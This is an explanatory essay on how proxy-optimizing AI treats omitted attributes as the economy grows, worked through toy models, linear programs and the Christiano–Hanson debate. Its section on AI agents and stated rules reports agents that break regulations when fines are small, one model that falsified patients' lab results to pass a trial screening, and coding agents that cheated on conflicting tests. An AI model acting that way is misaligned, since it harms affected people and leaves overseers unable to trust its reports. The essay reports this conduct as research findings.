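# Proxy optimization under economic growth: what happens to the attributes an objective leaves out

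## The omitted-attribute model and the question growth raises

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, a proxy is an objective that stands in for someone's full values but depends on only some of the things that person cares about. For example, a video site might rank clips by watch time and leave out whether viewers later think the time was well spent, which is harder to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a capable optimizer that pursues a proxy with limited resources. In the model, the optimizer drains resources from whatever the proxy leaves out. The model keeps total resources fixed, but real economies grow. Growth could in principle supply more of both what the proxy includes and what it leaves out. People disagree about how dangerous proxy-driven AI would be partly because they disagree about whether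 this would happen.

### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world by a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, where an attribute is any feature of the world that a person values. The person's true utility, U, depends on all L attributes and rises strictly with each one when the others are held fixed. Pollution would therefore enter the list as clean air.

Resources and technology limit which states are possible. A function C represents these limits, and a state s is possible when C(s) ≤ 0. The possible states form the feasible set. Its outer edge, where C(s) = 0, is the frontier, which economists call the production possibility frontier. C strictly increases with every attribute, so everything people value draws on the same limited resources. Inside the frontier, one attribute can rise without another falling, but on the frontier, raising one means lowering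 another. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the lowest level it can physically reach.

The person cannot change the world directly and must act through a machine, which the paper calls the robot. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so the person cannot give the robot U itself, which would solve the problem. Instead, the person picks J attributes, fewer than L, and gives the robot a proxy that depends only on those. The chosen attributes are called mentioned and the rest omitted. The robot then changes the world continuously from its starting state, staying within the feasible set, and in the long run raises the proxy as high as the constraint permits (or without limit, if there is no ceiling). The model assumes very little else about the robot, and the robot is not hostile to the omitted attributes.

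The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility rises at first, because the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and early gains in revenue reduce them only slightly, but then it levels off and falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tested every other pair of attributes as the proxy and found an eventual loss of true utility each time.

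A short calculation, not from the paper, illustrates the size of the gap. Suppose the proxy is the sum of its two attributes and every lower bound is zero. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5, for a true utility of 20. The state that maximizes the proxy has revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two attributes at zero, for a true utility of about 14.1.

The general theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that such a state need not be bad, and that a loss of true utility is guaranteed only under further conditions.

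### Two attributes and a budget of 10

A smaller example has two attributes, x and y, and a budget of 10, so the frontier is the line x + y = 10. Each attribute has a lower bound of 0. The world starts at (5, 5), and the proxy counts only x.

At (5, 5) there is no slack, so the optimizer can raise x only by lowering y by the same amount. It moves to (6, 4), then to (9, 1), and stops at (10, 0), where there is no y left to convert. An optimum with at least one attribute at its lowest allowed level is called a corner solution. Someone who needs some of both x and y may lose a great deal in the move from (5, 5) to (10, 0), though someone who regards them as perfectly interchangeable loses nothing.

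If the budget grows by a factor of g, the frontier becomes x + y = 10g. With g = 2, the budget is 20, and the world could move from (5, 5) to (10, 10), which doubles both attributes, or to (15, 5), which triples x and leaves y unchanged. Growth therefore makes it possible to increase x without reducing y, which was impossible from the starting point under the original budget. This does not establish whether an optimizer that counts only x would ever stop at (15, 5).

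### Christiano's scenario

Growth entered the AI debate through Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), which contains no equations. The essay starts by contrasting goals that are easy to measure over short periods with goals that are not. A campaign can persuade a voter by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but trial and error can't help him find out which candidate would bring about the society he wants. Christiano also contrasts reported crimes with actual crimes, and wealth on paper with effective control over resources.

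Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for any measurable target. In his scenario, people build proxies for what they care about and, for a while, patch them as problems appear. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning and has to proceed by trial and error on a measurable target of its own. By then companies profit mostly by manipulating people and capturing their regulators, and law enforcement suppresses complaints. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The second half of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence and has a more violent ending.

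Measurable goals here correspond to mentioned attributes and hard-to-measure goals to omitted ones, but the fit with the model is loose in a way that matters for growth. In the model, people really value x, and the harm comes from neglecting y. In several of Christiano's cases, the measurement itself becomes unreliable, as when reported crime falls but nobody is safer. The model can still describe such cases if reported safety and actual safety are treated as separate attributes and the second is omitted. The mentioned attribute is then worth very little in itself, so people gain little when a bigger budget buys more of it.

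Christiano also lets the budget grow. He writes that "people really will be getting richer for a while," and he expects educated observers to be unsure whether the state of affairs is good or bad.

The economist Robin Hanson thought the pessimism unwarranted. In economics, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, and agents can earn "agency rents", extra income they get because their employer can't see everything they know and do. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that such rents and losses plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the activity as a whole. If a tenth of the value is lost, people keep 90 out of 100 at first and 900 out of 1,000 after the economy has grown tenfold, so they are far better off. Hanson also knew of nothing in the large literature on agency to show that smarter agents cause more trouble.

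That last point is weaker than it looks, because economists have hardly studied the case that worries Christiano. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020) searched for models in which the employer reasons less well than the agent and found two papers. Hanson's proportional scaling also fits poorly with the two-attribute example, where the optimizer takes all of y and not a steady share of it. The scaling may still hold for the total value people receive, which is what Hanson was talking about.

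Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents. He said it did not, and later discussions keep returning to one remark from his answer: "The availability of AI still probably increases humans' absolute wealth." He compared the case to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms as long as there is no conflict. But people stand to lose their share of influence over the future, and he thinks they care about that as well as how much they own.

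Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* challenges the optimism about absolute wealth by describing how human wages could crash. If AI workers multiply as fast as their hardware can be manufactured, and factories and roads don't keep up, each additional worker, human or AI, adds less output than the last. People who live on wages could then get poorer while the economy's total budget grew, though owners of capital might do very well. The omitted-attribute model can't show how the gains are divided because it includes only one person.

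### The objection from history

A different challenge came from Grue_Slinky (2019), a user of the online forum LessWrong, whose *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raised three objections to the first half of Christiano's essay without claiming that any was decisive. One objection appeals to historical precedent, using the example of George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, the first practical method for solving large linear optimization problems. Dantzig let a computer plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever it prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer had him eating 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. Grue_Slinky argues that people apply a new tool too widely, find out where it stops working, and rarely do large-scale harm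 on the way. Someone in 1950 might have feared that people in the age of the algorithm would forget love, honor and justice because no one could compute them, but in Grue_Slinky's view that did not happen.

The vinegar in Dantzig's diet is a fair example of what the model predicts. Linear problems have their optima at corners of the feasible set, and his program evidently had no term for whether a person could swallow the result. He came to no harm because he checked the program's recommendation before eating. The precedent therefore supports the claim that people notice absurd results and reject them, but it has little bearing on what a larger budget does. Another forum user commented that the early algorithms only gave recommendations, which people could accept or ignore, whereas Christiano has in mind systems that act with some autonomy.

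Carlier and Davidson report in a footnote that the researcher Ben Garfinkel made a version of the objection that does concern growth. He observed that since the industrial revolution, societies have used more and more proxies and optimized them harder and harder, and life has kept getting better. This version is the more serious of the two, but it is about overall welfare, which can rise while particular omitted attributes fall. People also revised their proxies during those two centuries, which the robot in the model cannot do for itself.

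Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, replied to Grue_Slinky that the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy (he put it at more than 90%), and that history has no real precedent for this. Grue_Slinky had also seen no sign of the scenario by the end of the 2010s, and Shah answered that AI's economic impact was very minor. That was a good answer in 2019 but is much weaker now.

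Shah concedes in the rest of his reply that when he pictures the scenario without the violent second half, he usually imagines everyone alive leading a great life, with love, honor and justice still present but little control over what comes next. That world is better than the present one from moment to moment. It is a catastrophe only on what he calls a total view, which counts all the value the future could have held, more than 99% of which he thinks is lost. He added that he had once described this picture to about six people interested in AI safety, and all of them had instead read Christiano's scenario as worse than the present from day to day.

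In Shah's picture, the attribute y is humanity's share of influence over the future. A bigger budget can supply more clean air or leisure, but it cannot supply more of this share, because shares add up to one however rich the world becomes. Carlier and Davidson were not sure why anyone should care about the fraction of influence rather than the total, and guessed that the two are linked because influence is zero-sum and resources are finite.

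Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, looked for historical precedents on the other side. The Māori were at first better off economically for trading with the British, and each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns fared terribly in the wars that followed. But in 1848 alone, over 30% of New Zealand changed hands for the equivalent of about 225,000 of today's New Zealand dollars, and within a few decades the Māori had lost much of their say over the country's future. Clarke calls his historical evidence far from decisive. He also described how people had read Christiano's ending. The readings range from humanity slowly dying out to a world much better than today's, in which repeated corrections to the proxies captured most of what people value. Between these are lives spent in addictive and unrewarding virtual worlds, and a world better than today's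 in which people keep some influence.

### Two separate questions

Much of this argument conflates two questions that the small example separates. The first is whether growth changes where the omitted attributes end up, that is, whether y still goes to 0 when the budget is 20 or 200. The second is whether people end up better off regardless. If y does go to 0, a person who began at (5, 5) might now have 20 units of x, or 200, and we can't tell from y alone whether that is a better life. Hanson and Garfinkel were arguing about the second question. Christiano, in the remark about absolute wealth, half agreed with them on it and based his argument on something growth does not restore.

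Richard Ngo (2021) pressed Christiano on this point in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. Ngo wrote that making the scenario a plausible long-term concern requires reasons to think the harms outweigh the benefits, and that someone a few centuries ago could have written a similar warning about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano replied that people might benefit enormously and still lose relative influence, and that his claim had little to do with the balance of harm and benefit. He answered the comparison with muscle by arguing that physical power serves one long-term goal about as well as another, while automated reasoning may serve some goals, such as those close to what its training rewarded, much better than others. In terms of the example, older machines moved the whole frontier outward (neutral growth), while AI might move it mainly in the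 direction of x (biased growth).

Proofs, experiments and historical records help answer the two questions in different ways. A proof gives an exact answer for any world that meets its assumptions, but does not show whether ours does. An experimenter can hold a learning system's proxy fixed, make the optimizer more capable and measure both the proxy and the true objective, though a more capable optimizer is not the same as a larger budget. Records from farming, transport and government cover decades of real growth under real targets, but people kept changing the targets, and no one can rerun those decades with the targets fixed.

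## What the proof implies when the budget grows

With a budget of 20, an optimizer that counts only x would not stop at (15, 5), because it could still turn the 5 units of y into 5 more of x. The same trade is available at every budget, and the proof of the general theorem consists almost entirely of this argument.

### The proof, step by step

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue by contradiction. Suppose the world settles on a state s* in which some omitted attribute k is above its lower bound.

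1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε. This is physically possible because k is above its lower bound.
2. The constraint function C strictly increases with every attribute, so lowering k reduces C. Some resources are now free.
3. Use them to raise a mentioned attribute, number j, by a small amount δ. Because C is continuous, a small enough δ keeps the state feasible.
4. Compare the proxy before and after. It does not depend on k, so the loss of ε cost nothing. It strictly increases with j, so the gain of δ raised it.

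The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than s*. The model assumes the optimizer eventually reaches the highest feasible proxy score, so it cannot end at s*. Every omitted attribute must therefore end at its lower bound.

The proof does not depend on the size of the budget. It assumes that the proxy rises with each mentioned attribute and ignores the omitted ones, and that every attribute uses resources. The last assumption fails for an omitted attribute that helps to produce a mentioned one. In the two-attribute example, growth replaces the limit x + y = 10 with x + y = 10g, and all four steps still hold. The optimum moves from (10, 0) to (10g, 0), so y does not increase. If the lower bound of y were 1, the optimum would move from (9, 1) to (10g − 1, 1), again with no increase in y.

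The rate of exchange does not matter either. The optimizer will give up a large amount ε of y to gain a tiny amount δ of x. This is why y isn't safe even in a society rich enough to keep it by giving up only a small share of its total x. An optimizer that gets nothing from y won't give up even a small amount of x to keep it.

### The recommendation site at larger budgets

As the budget grows in the content-recommendation example, the optimizer gives up unmentioned attributes for very small gains in the proxy. Suppose that users have more attention to give, so that the limit on the sum of squares rises from 100 to 200 and then to 400. As before, the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and every lower bound is zero. The optimizer splits the whole limit equally between these two attributes, so each equals the square root of half the limit. This calculation is not in the paper.

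| Limit on the sum of squares | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Each attribute if the optimizer maximized the sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.07 | 0 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 7.07 |
| 400 | 14.14 | 0 | 10 |

Because the limit applies to the squares of the levels, quadrupling it only doubles the attainable levels. Diversity and well-being stay at zero as the limit grows. The total of the four attributes rises, which may or may not make up for the loss.

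If the site had to keep diversity and well-being at 5 each, their levels in the best state under the original limit, the highest possible proxy score would be 29% lower at a limit of 100, 13% lower at 200, and about 6% lower at 400. As the limit grows, preserving these attributes lowers the score by a smaller percentage, but the optimizer still doesn't preserve them, because removing them still raises the score. At a limit of 400, removing the last unit of well-being adds about 0.035 to a proxy score of 28, half of what it adds at a limit of 100.

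### Linear programs

The same pattern appears in linear programming, a method for choosing how much of each activity to carry out when the objective and the use of each resource are weighted sums of the activities. In the textbook chapter *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, McCarl and Spreen (1997) consider a modeler who divides every resource limit by the same number, for instance to count in thousands. This divides every activity in the best plan, and the value of the objective, by that number. The shadow prices, which measure how much one more unit of each resource would add to the objective, stay the same. Neutral growth does the reverse. It multiplies every resource limit by a factor g, which multiplies every activity in the best plan by g, so an activity at zero stays at zero.

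Another chapter of the textbook, *Solution of LP Problems* (2023), explains why so many activities are at zero to begin with. A linear program has a best plan in which no more activities are above zero than there are resource limits. To test whether an idle activity is worth starting, the modeler values the resources one unit would use at their shadow prices and subtracts what the unit would contribute to the objective. If the result, called the reduced cost, is positive, the activity should stay idle. The formula does not include the total amount of each resource.

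The chapter's example is a shop with capacity for 12 vans and 280 hours of labor. A "fancy" van takes 25 hours and earns $2,000, while a "fine" van takes 20 hours and earns $1,700. The best plan is 8 fancy vans and 4 fine ones. Capacity for one more van would be worth $500, and one more hour of labor would be worth $60.

Suppose the shop could also build a van with wheelchair access, an attribute that people value but that adds nothing to the shop's profit. Each accessible van would take one unit of capacity, worth $500, and 20 hours of labor, worth $1,200, so building one would reduce profit by $1,700. If the shop's capacity and labor both double, the most profitable plan becomes 16 fancy vans and 8 fine ones. The shop still builds no accessible vans, because each would still reduce profit by $1,700.

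McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, applies similar mathematics to an economy in which no human takes part in production or management. The model comes from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who published it in 1939. The economy's objective is total human consumption, weighted by market prices. McAllester shows that a plan cannot be improved by any small change if and only if there are shadow prices at which every running process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

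A process whose only product is something nobody can buy, such as quiet streets, uses inputs that have a price and earns nothing. It therefore stays idle however large the economy becomes, unless other processes need quiet streets. The prices of goods on sale change as the economy grows, so an idle process that makes such goods can become profitable if people grow willing to pay enough for them.

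### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig's diet program produced results of this kind, although Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, traces the vinegar and bouillon cubes it chose to different mistakes. He ran the program at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight. It chose from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. The objective was to make him feel as full as possible, which he measured by the weight of each food minus the weight of its water.

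The 500 gallons of vinegar came from an error in Dantzig's source, which listed vinegar as containing no water, so the program treated all of it as filling. The program chose 200 bouillon cubes a day because the official nutritional requirements omitted an upper limit on salt. When Dantzig asked why, his doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out.

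He then capped bouillon at three cubes a day, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. When he capped the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced it. His wife, Anne, then put him on her own diet, based partly on the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

The solution to Dantzig's diet program included 200 bouillon cubes. If he had doubled the calorie limit and every other limit, it would have included 400, so a more generous diet would not have helped.

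An earlier test of Dantzig's simplex method shows the same thing on a larger scale. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods. The problem had nine equations, so a cheapest diet needs no more than nine of the foods and leaves out at least 68. Feeding a thousand people on that diet would take a thousand times as much of the same foods and would still leave out the rest.

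### Attributes that are in the objective

Growth has a different effect on attributes that the objective includes. If the optimizer in the two-attribute example maximized x times y, it would choose (5, 5) with a budget of 10, (10, 10) with a budget of 20 and (50, 50) with a budget of 100.

John Quah's *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (2007) gives general conditions for this kind of result, in which the best choice of every good rises as the set of possible choices expands. Two conditions on the objective and two on costs are together sufficient. Each good has diminishing or constant returns in the objective, and having more of one good never lowers the marginal value of another. The marginal cost of each good never falls as its quantity rises, and producing more of one good never raises the marginal cost of another.

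Revenue and engagement quality meet these conditions in the recommendation example, and they do rise together, from 7.07 to 10 to 14.14.

The result rules out a fall in an omitted attribute y as the budget grows, but it gives no reason to expect a rise. Quah uses "increasing" to mean "not decreasing." A proxy that ignores y can meet all the conditions, and the conclusion then holds for y only because y is 0 both before and after the budget grows.

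*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses an economic model to show what changes when an AI agent values what its owner wants as well as a proxy. A firm gives the agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its score on the task, and each extra unit of capacity it diverts to the task adds less to the score. It therefore diverts capacity only until the last unit adds as much to its score as it takes away from profit. Some useful work remains because the first units of it are so profitable.

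With prices and risks fixed, Quah's conditions imply that an agent with more capacity does at least as much useful work as before. But both may change. In Pinter's model, diverted capacity raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to them. Agents can end up diverting a great deal of capacity because they expect others to do so. Including useful work in the objective keeps the amount done above zero, but it may still be far less than the owners want.

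The theorem covers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. The paper then gives a condition under which such proxies can also be catastrophic. An attribute can therefore fare badly even when the objective includes it, if the objective combines it with the others in the wrong way.

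### Biased growth

So far we have assumed that growth is neutral, meaning that it expands the frontier equally in every direction. Real growth is often biased, and biased growth can shrink even an attribute that the objective includes.

In the van shop, for example, if capacity rises from 12 to 13 while labor stays at 280 hours, the best plan has 5 more fine vans and 4 fewer fancy ones. With capacity for 14, the shop builds 14 fine vans and no fancy ones, even though each fancy van earns more and the objective counts that profit in full. Fine vans need less labor, so they make better use of the added capacity.

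In international trade, economists call this effect Rybczynski's theorem. At fixed prices, an increase in one resource raises the output of the good that relies on it more and lowers the output of the other. In a supplement to his paper, Quah treats the theorem as a case of a more general result for two goods. Under a mild condition on the objective, the output of a good will not fall if, after growth, producing one more unit of it requires giving up no more of the other good than before.

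AI may produce a strong bias of this sort, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call "measurability-biased technical change" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the important division is now between tasks people can measure and tasks they can't. Economists have usually drawn it between skilled and unskilled workers, with modern technology favoring the skilled. More computing power lowers the cost of automating anything with a metric, however much skill it once took. Checking whether the work served its purpose still depends on human time and experience, so the cost of checking falls much more slowly, if at all.

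In the two-attribute example, suppose technology triples the amount of x that each unit of resources yields and does nothing for y. The corner moves from (10, 0) to (30, 0). The optimizer leaves y at zero, as it would under neutral growth, but anyone who wants to protect y must now give up 3 units of x, which the proxy counts, for each unit of y. Under neutral growth, they would still give up only 1.

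Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy," in which measured output soars while human control declines. They derive this from assumed cost curves and do not measure it in an existing economy. They also describe an effect that could offset it. As AI turns more of the world into data, people could use that data to add to an objective some attributes they now have to leave out.

### Growth in what an optimizer can do

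Neither neutral nor biased growth takes y below zero in the example, because zero is its lower bound. New technology can lower that bound. A website that people visit on a desktop computer can take up only the hours they spend at a desk, but a phone app can also reach them at dinner and in bed. If the objective omits undisturbed time, the app can reduce it further than the website could.

Suppose the budget in the example is 20 and the lower bound of y drops from 0 to −5. The optimizer moves from (20, 0) to (25, −5). The new value of y is worse than any that was possible before, even though the budget is still 20.

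The lower bound on an omitted attribute is also central to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, which gives conditions for a guaranteed loss. Roughly, the theorem applies when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Optimizing the proxy will then bring true utility to or below any given level, however low, if the bound is low enough. A technology that both enlarges the budget and lowers the bound can therefore increase both the potential harm and the potential gain.

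Growth can also add new options, which makes it harder to check an AI system's values before anyone relies on it. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railroad switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. Suppose the developers accept any agent whose values differ from their own in no more than a quarter of the settings. An agent that agrees with them about the other three settings but prefers the crash to all of them would pass. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and ruling out every such agent would require a disagreement rate below 1 in 1,024. This worst case shows that a disastrous agent could pass the check, not that training is likely to produce one.

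### When the world never settles

The theorem applies only if the optimizer settles on a state. If the economy grows forever, x can rise forever, so the optimizer may never settle on one.

Stating the result for one period at a time avoids the difficulty. If the optimizer has raised the proxy as high as a period's budget allows, then every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that period. The proof uses the same trade of ε for δ. With budgets of 10, 20 and 40 in successive periods, the optimizer is at (10, 0), then (20, 0), then (40, 0).

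This version requires more of the optimizer than the original did. The original model sets no deadline, and where the proxy has no ceiling, the optimizer only has to raise it without limit. That is very easy when the budget keeps growing. For example, if the budget doubles each period and the optimizer always splits it evenly between x and y, the allocation goes from (5, 5) to (10, 10) to (20, 20). The proxy tends to infinity even though the optimizer gets only half of the attainable x in each period, and y tends to infinity too.

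Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognize that proxy optimization may never settle. To show that their second theorem needs its conditions, they construct cases in which the proxy rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to at least a fixed level. Under endless growth, then, what happens to y depends on how close the optimizer comes to the best available score in each period, not only on whether it pushes its proxy toward infinity.

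### Optimizers that are slower than growth

An optimizer heading for the corner may also take a long time to get there, and growth can hide its progress. Suppose the world starts at (5, 5), and each period y's share of the budget halves while the budget is multiplied by 2.5. The share falls from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, but the budget rises from 10 to 25 to 62.5, so the amount of y rises from 5 to 6.25 to 7.81.

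Whether y rises or falls depends on how fast the budget grows and how fast y's share of it shrinks. Each period, y is multiplied by the budget's growth factor times the fraction of its share that remains. Here that is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so y rises by a quarter each period. If the budget grew by a factor of only 1.5 each period, y would fall from 5 to 3.75 to 2.81. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, y keeps rising as long as its share shrinks by less than about 2.9% a year.

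The rise in y lasts only as long as the budget keeps growing. If the budget stops at 62.5 and the share keeps halving, y drops from 7.81 to 3.91 and then to 1.95. Someone who saw only the first three periods might conclude that the optimizer was good for y. The falling share would be a reason to doubt this, but not proof against it, since people who already have plenty of y may themselves prefer to spend a smaller share on it.

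An optimizer can also be slow because it controls only new resources. Existing buildings, staff and habits may be hard to redirect. If the budget grows from 10 to 20 and the optimizer can direct only the additional 10, it puts all 10 into x and the world does reach (15, 5). The limit on the optimizer's control protects y in this case, but the protection weakens as old resources wear out and the optimizer chooses their replacements. If a tenth of the resources behind y wear out each period and their replacements go to x, y falls from 5 to 4.5 to 4.05, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

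## Minimum levels and revised objectives

People can protect an omitted attribute with a floor, a minimum level that a rule sets above the attribute's physical lower bound. For example, a law might require a dam operator to leave a certain flow of water in the river, however much electricity that water could generate. The theorem then holds with the floor in place of the lower bound, so the optimizer stops reducing y only when it reaches the floor.

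### Fixed and indexed floors

In the two-attribute example, a floor of 2 on y moves the optimum from (10, 0) to (8, 2). The optimum becomes (18, 2) if the budget doubles and (98, 2) if it grows tenfold. However large the budget becomes, y stays at 2 and all the growth goes to x.

The amount of y grows only if its minimum rises. Suppose the rule reserves 20% of the budget for y. The optimizer still keeps as little y as the rule allows, so the optimum is again (8, 2) at the start, but it moves to (16, 4) when the budget doubles and to (80, 20) when it grows tenfold.

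When growth favors x, the optimum depends on what the floor on y is indexed to. Suppose technology doubles the amount of x that each unit of resources yields. The economy still has 10 units of resources, so a floor at 20% of resources is still 2, and the optimum is (16, 2). A rule that required one unit of y for every four of x would give the same (8, 2) before the improvement, but about (13.3, 3.3) after it.

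Farming poses a similar choice. Higher yields let farmers grow the same amount of food on less land, but the land this frees does not automatically return to nature. *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* calls for policies that link yield increases to creating natural habitat, but concedes that probably none of these policies will spare land perfectly.

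### What a floor costs the optimizer

At the start, a floor of 2 reduces the x the optimizer can get from 10 to 8. Doubling the budget and doubling productivity in x both raise the highest possible x to 20, but they affect the reduction caused by the floor differently.

| | Highest possible x | x with the floor | Cost of the floor | Gain in x from each unit of y removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 8 | 2 (20%) | 1 |
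| Budget doubled | 20 | 18 | 2 (10%) | 1 |
| Productivity in x doubled | 20 | 16 | 4 (20%) | 2 |

Under neutral growth, keeping a fixed floor takes a smaller share of what the optimizer could otherwise have had, while the reward for each unit of breach stays the same. If only x becomes more productive, and its productivity doubles, that share doesn't change but the reward for each unit of breach doubles.

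These figures assume that the optimizer cannot cross the floor, but a real floor is a rule that someone has to enforce. In the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, people break a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose the expected penalty for removing all of y is 3 units of x. At the start the optimizer would gain only 2, so the floor holds. It also holds when the budget doubles, because the gain is still 2, but it fails when productivity in x doubles, because the gain is then 4. A floor at 20% of the budget fails even under neutral growth, because doubling the budget raises the floor to 4 units of y, which would yield 4 units of x. To deter a breach as the economy grows, the expected penalty has to exceed the floor multiplied by the amount of x that each unit of y would yield.

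*Agricultural intensification escalates future conservation costs* (Phelps, Carrasco and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where forest corresponds to y. More productive farming, which governments hoped would reduce the pressure to clear forest, also makes cleared land more profitable, so payments for leaving forest alone have to rise along with productivity. In the paper's model, the cost of preventing emissions from deforestation could be well above current and projected prices for carbon credits.

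A minimum level that covers a whole industry may cost the industry less than such estimates imply. *Economic costs of global forest protection may be overstated* models the wood industry and finds that protecting forests worldwide would benefit it slightly, because scarcer wood would sell at a higher price. However, buyers would pay that higher price, and any single company could still earn more by felling protected trees.

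### AI agents and stated rules

AI agents differ in whether they treat a rule as a fixed limit or weigh the penalty against the gain from breaking it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required the company to use suppliers with an environmental certificate, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated the requirement but mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, making the expected fine smaller than the saving, compliance fell in seven models, in one case from 100% to 34%. The other five complied every time.

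An agent can also appear to satisfy a rule by falsifying the records used to check it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents performance targets that conflicted with the rules in their instructions. In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. A model called MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the lab results of the other 25 so that they would pass the screening. Anyone who checked the edited records would have concluded that these patients met the trial's minimum requirements. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

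Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents had to follow a specification and pass a set of tests, one of which contradicted the specification. Five models cheated in 88% of their runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating which goal had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. None of these three experiments varied how much the agent could gain by breaking the rule, which biased growth would change.

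### Holding omitted attributes where they are

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level. Its proxy equals true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels. The proxy and true utility are then equal in every state the robot can reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

In the two-attribute example, this amounts to a fixed floor at the status quo. From (5, 5), y stays at 5 and all the growth goes to x, so true utility cannot fall, but people may still miss a much better mix. Suppose their true utility is √(xy), which for a given total is highest when x and y are equal. The table gives the outcome under each rule, with true utility after the colon.

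| Budget | Floor fixed at 2 | Floor at 20% of the budget | y held at 5 | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (8, 2): 4 | (8, 2): 4 | (5, 5): 5 | (5, 5): 5 |
| 20 | (18, 2): 6 | (16, 4): 8 | (15, 5): 8.66 | (10, 10): 10 |
| 100 | (98, 2): 14 | (80, 20): 40 | (95, 5): 21.8 | (50, 50): 50 |

Holding y at 5 gives people 87% of the best attainable utility when the budget is 20, but only 44% when it is 100. Setting the floor at 20% of the budget gives them 80% at every budget size. This is worse than holding y at 5 at first, but better once the budget passes 25.

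The main objection is that the robot cannot hold an attribute constant if nobody has identified it or can measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this difficulty and mention research that tries to avoid it by limiting how much the robot changes the world overall.

Growth makes a limit on overall change harder to use. The straight-line distance from (5, 5) to (15, 5) is 10, while the distance from (5, 5) to (10, 0) is only about 7.1. A simple penalty on distance would therefore penalize harmless growth more than the complete loss of y. One proposal is to measure change against how the world would have been without the AI system. That would exempt growth that would have happened anyway, but not growth that the system itself produces.

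### Revising the proxy

People can also let the robot change the omitted attributes but keep revising its proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off.

This guarantees nothing if the robot can waste resources. It might destroy a huge amount of y for a tiny gain in x, and the only sure protection is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for those in the proxy.

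The person then has to decide which attributes to include. The sensitivity of an attribute is the rate at which true utility rises as more of the budget goes to it. Formally, it is ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ, where sᵢ is the level of the attribute. With true utility √(xy), the sensitivities at (15, 5) are about 0.29 for x and 0.87 for y, so the next unit of resources raises true utility about three times as much if it goes to y.

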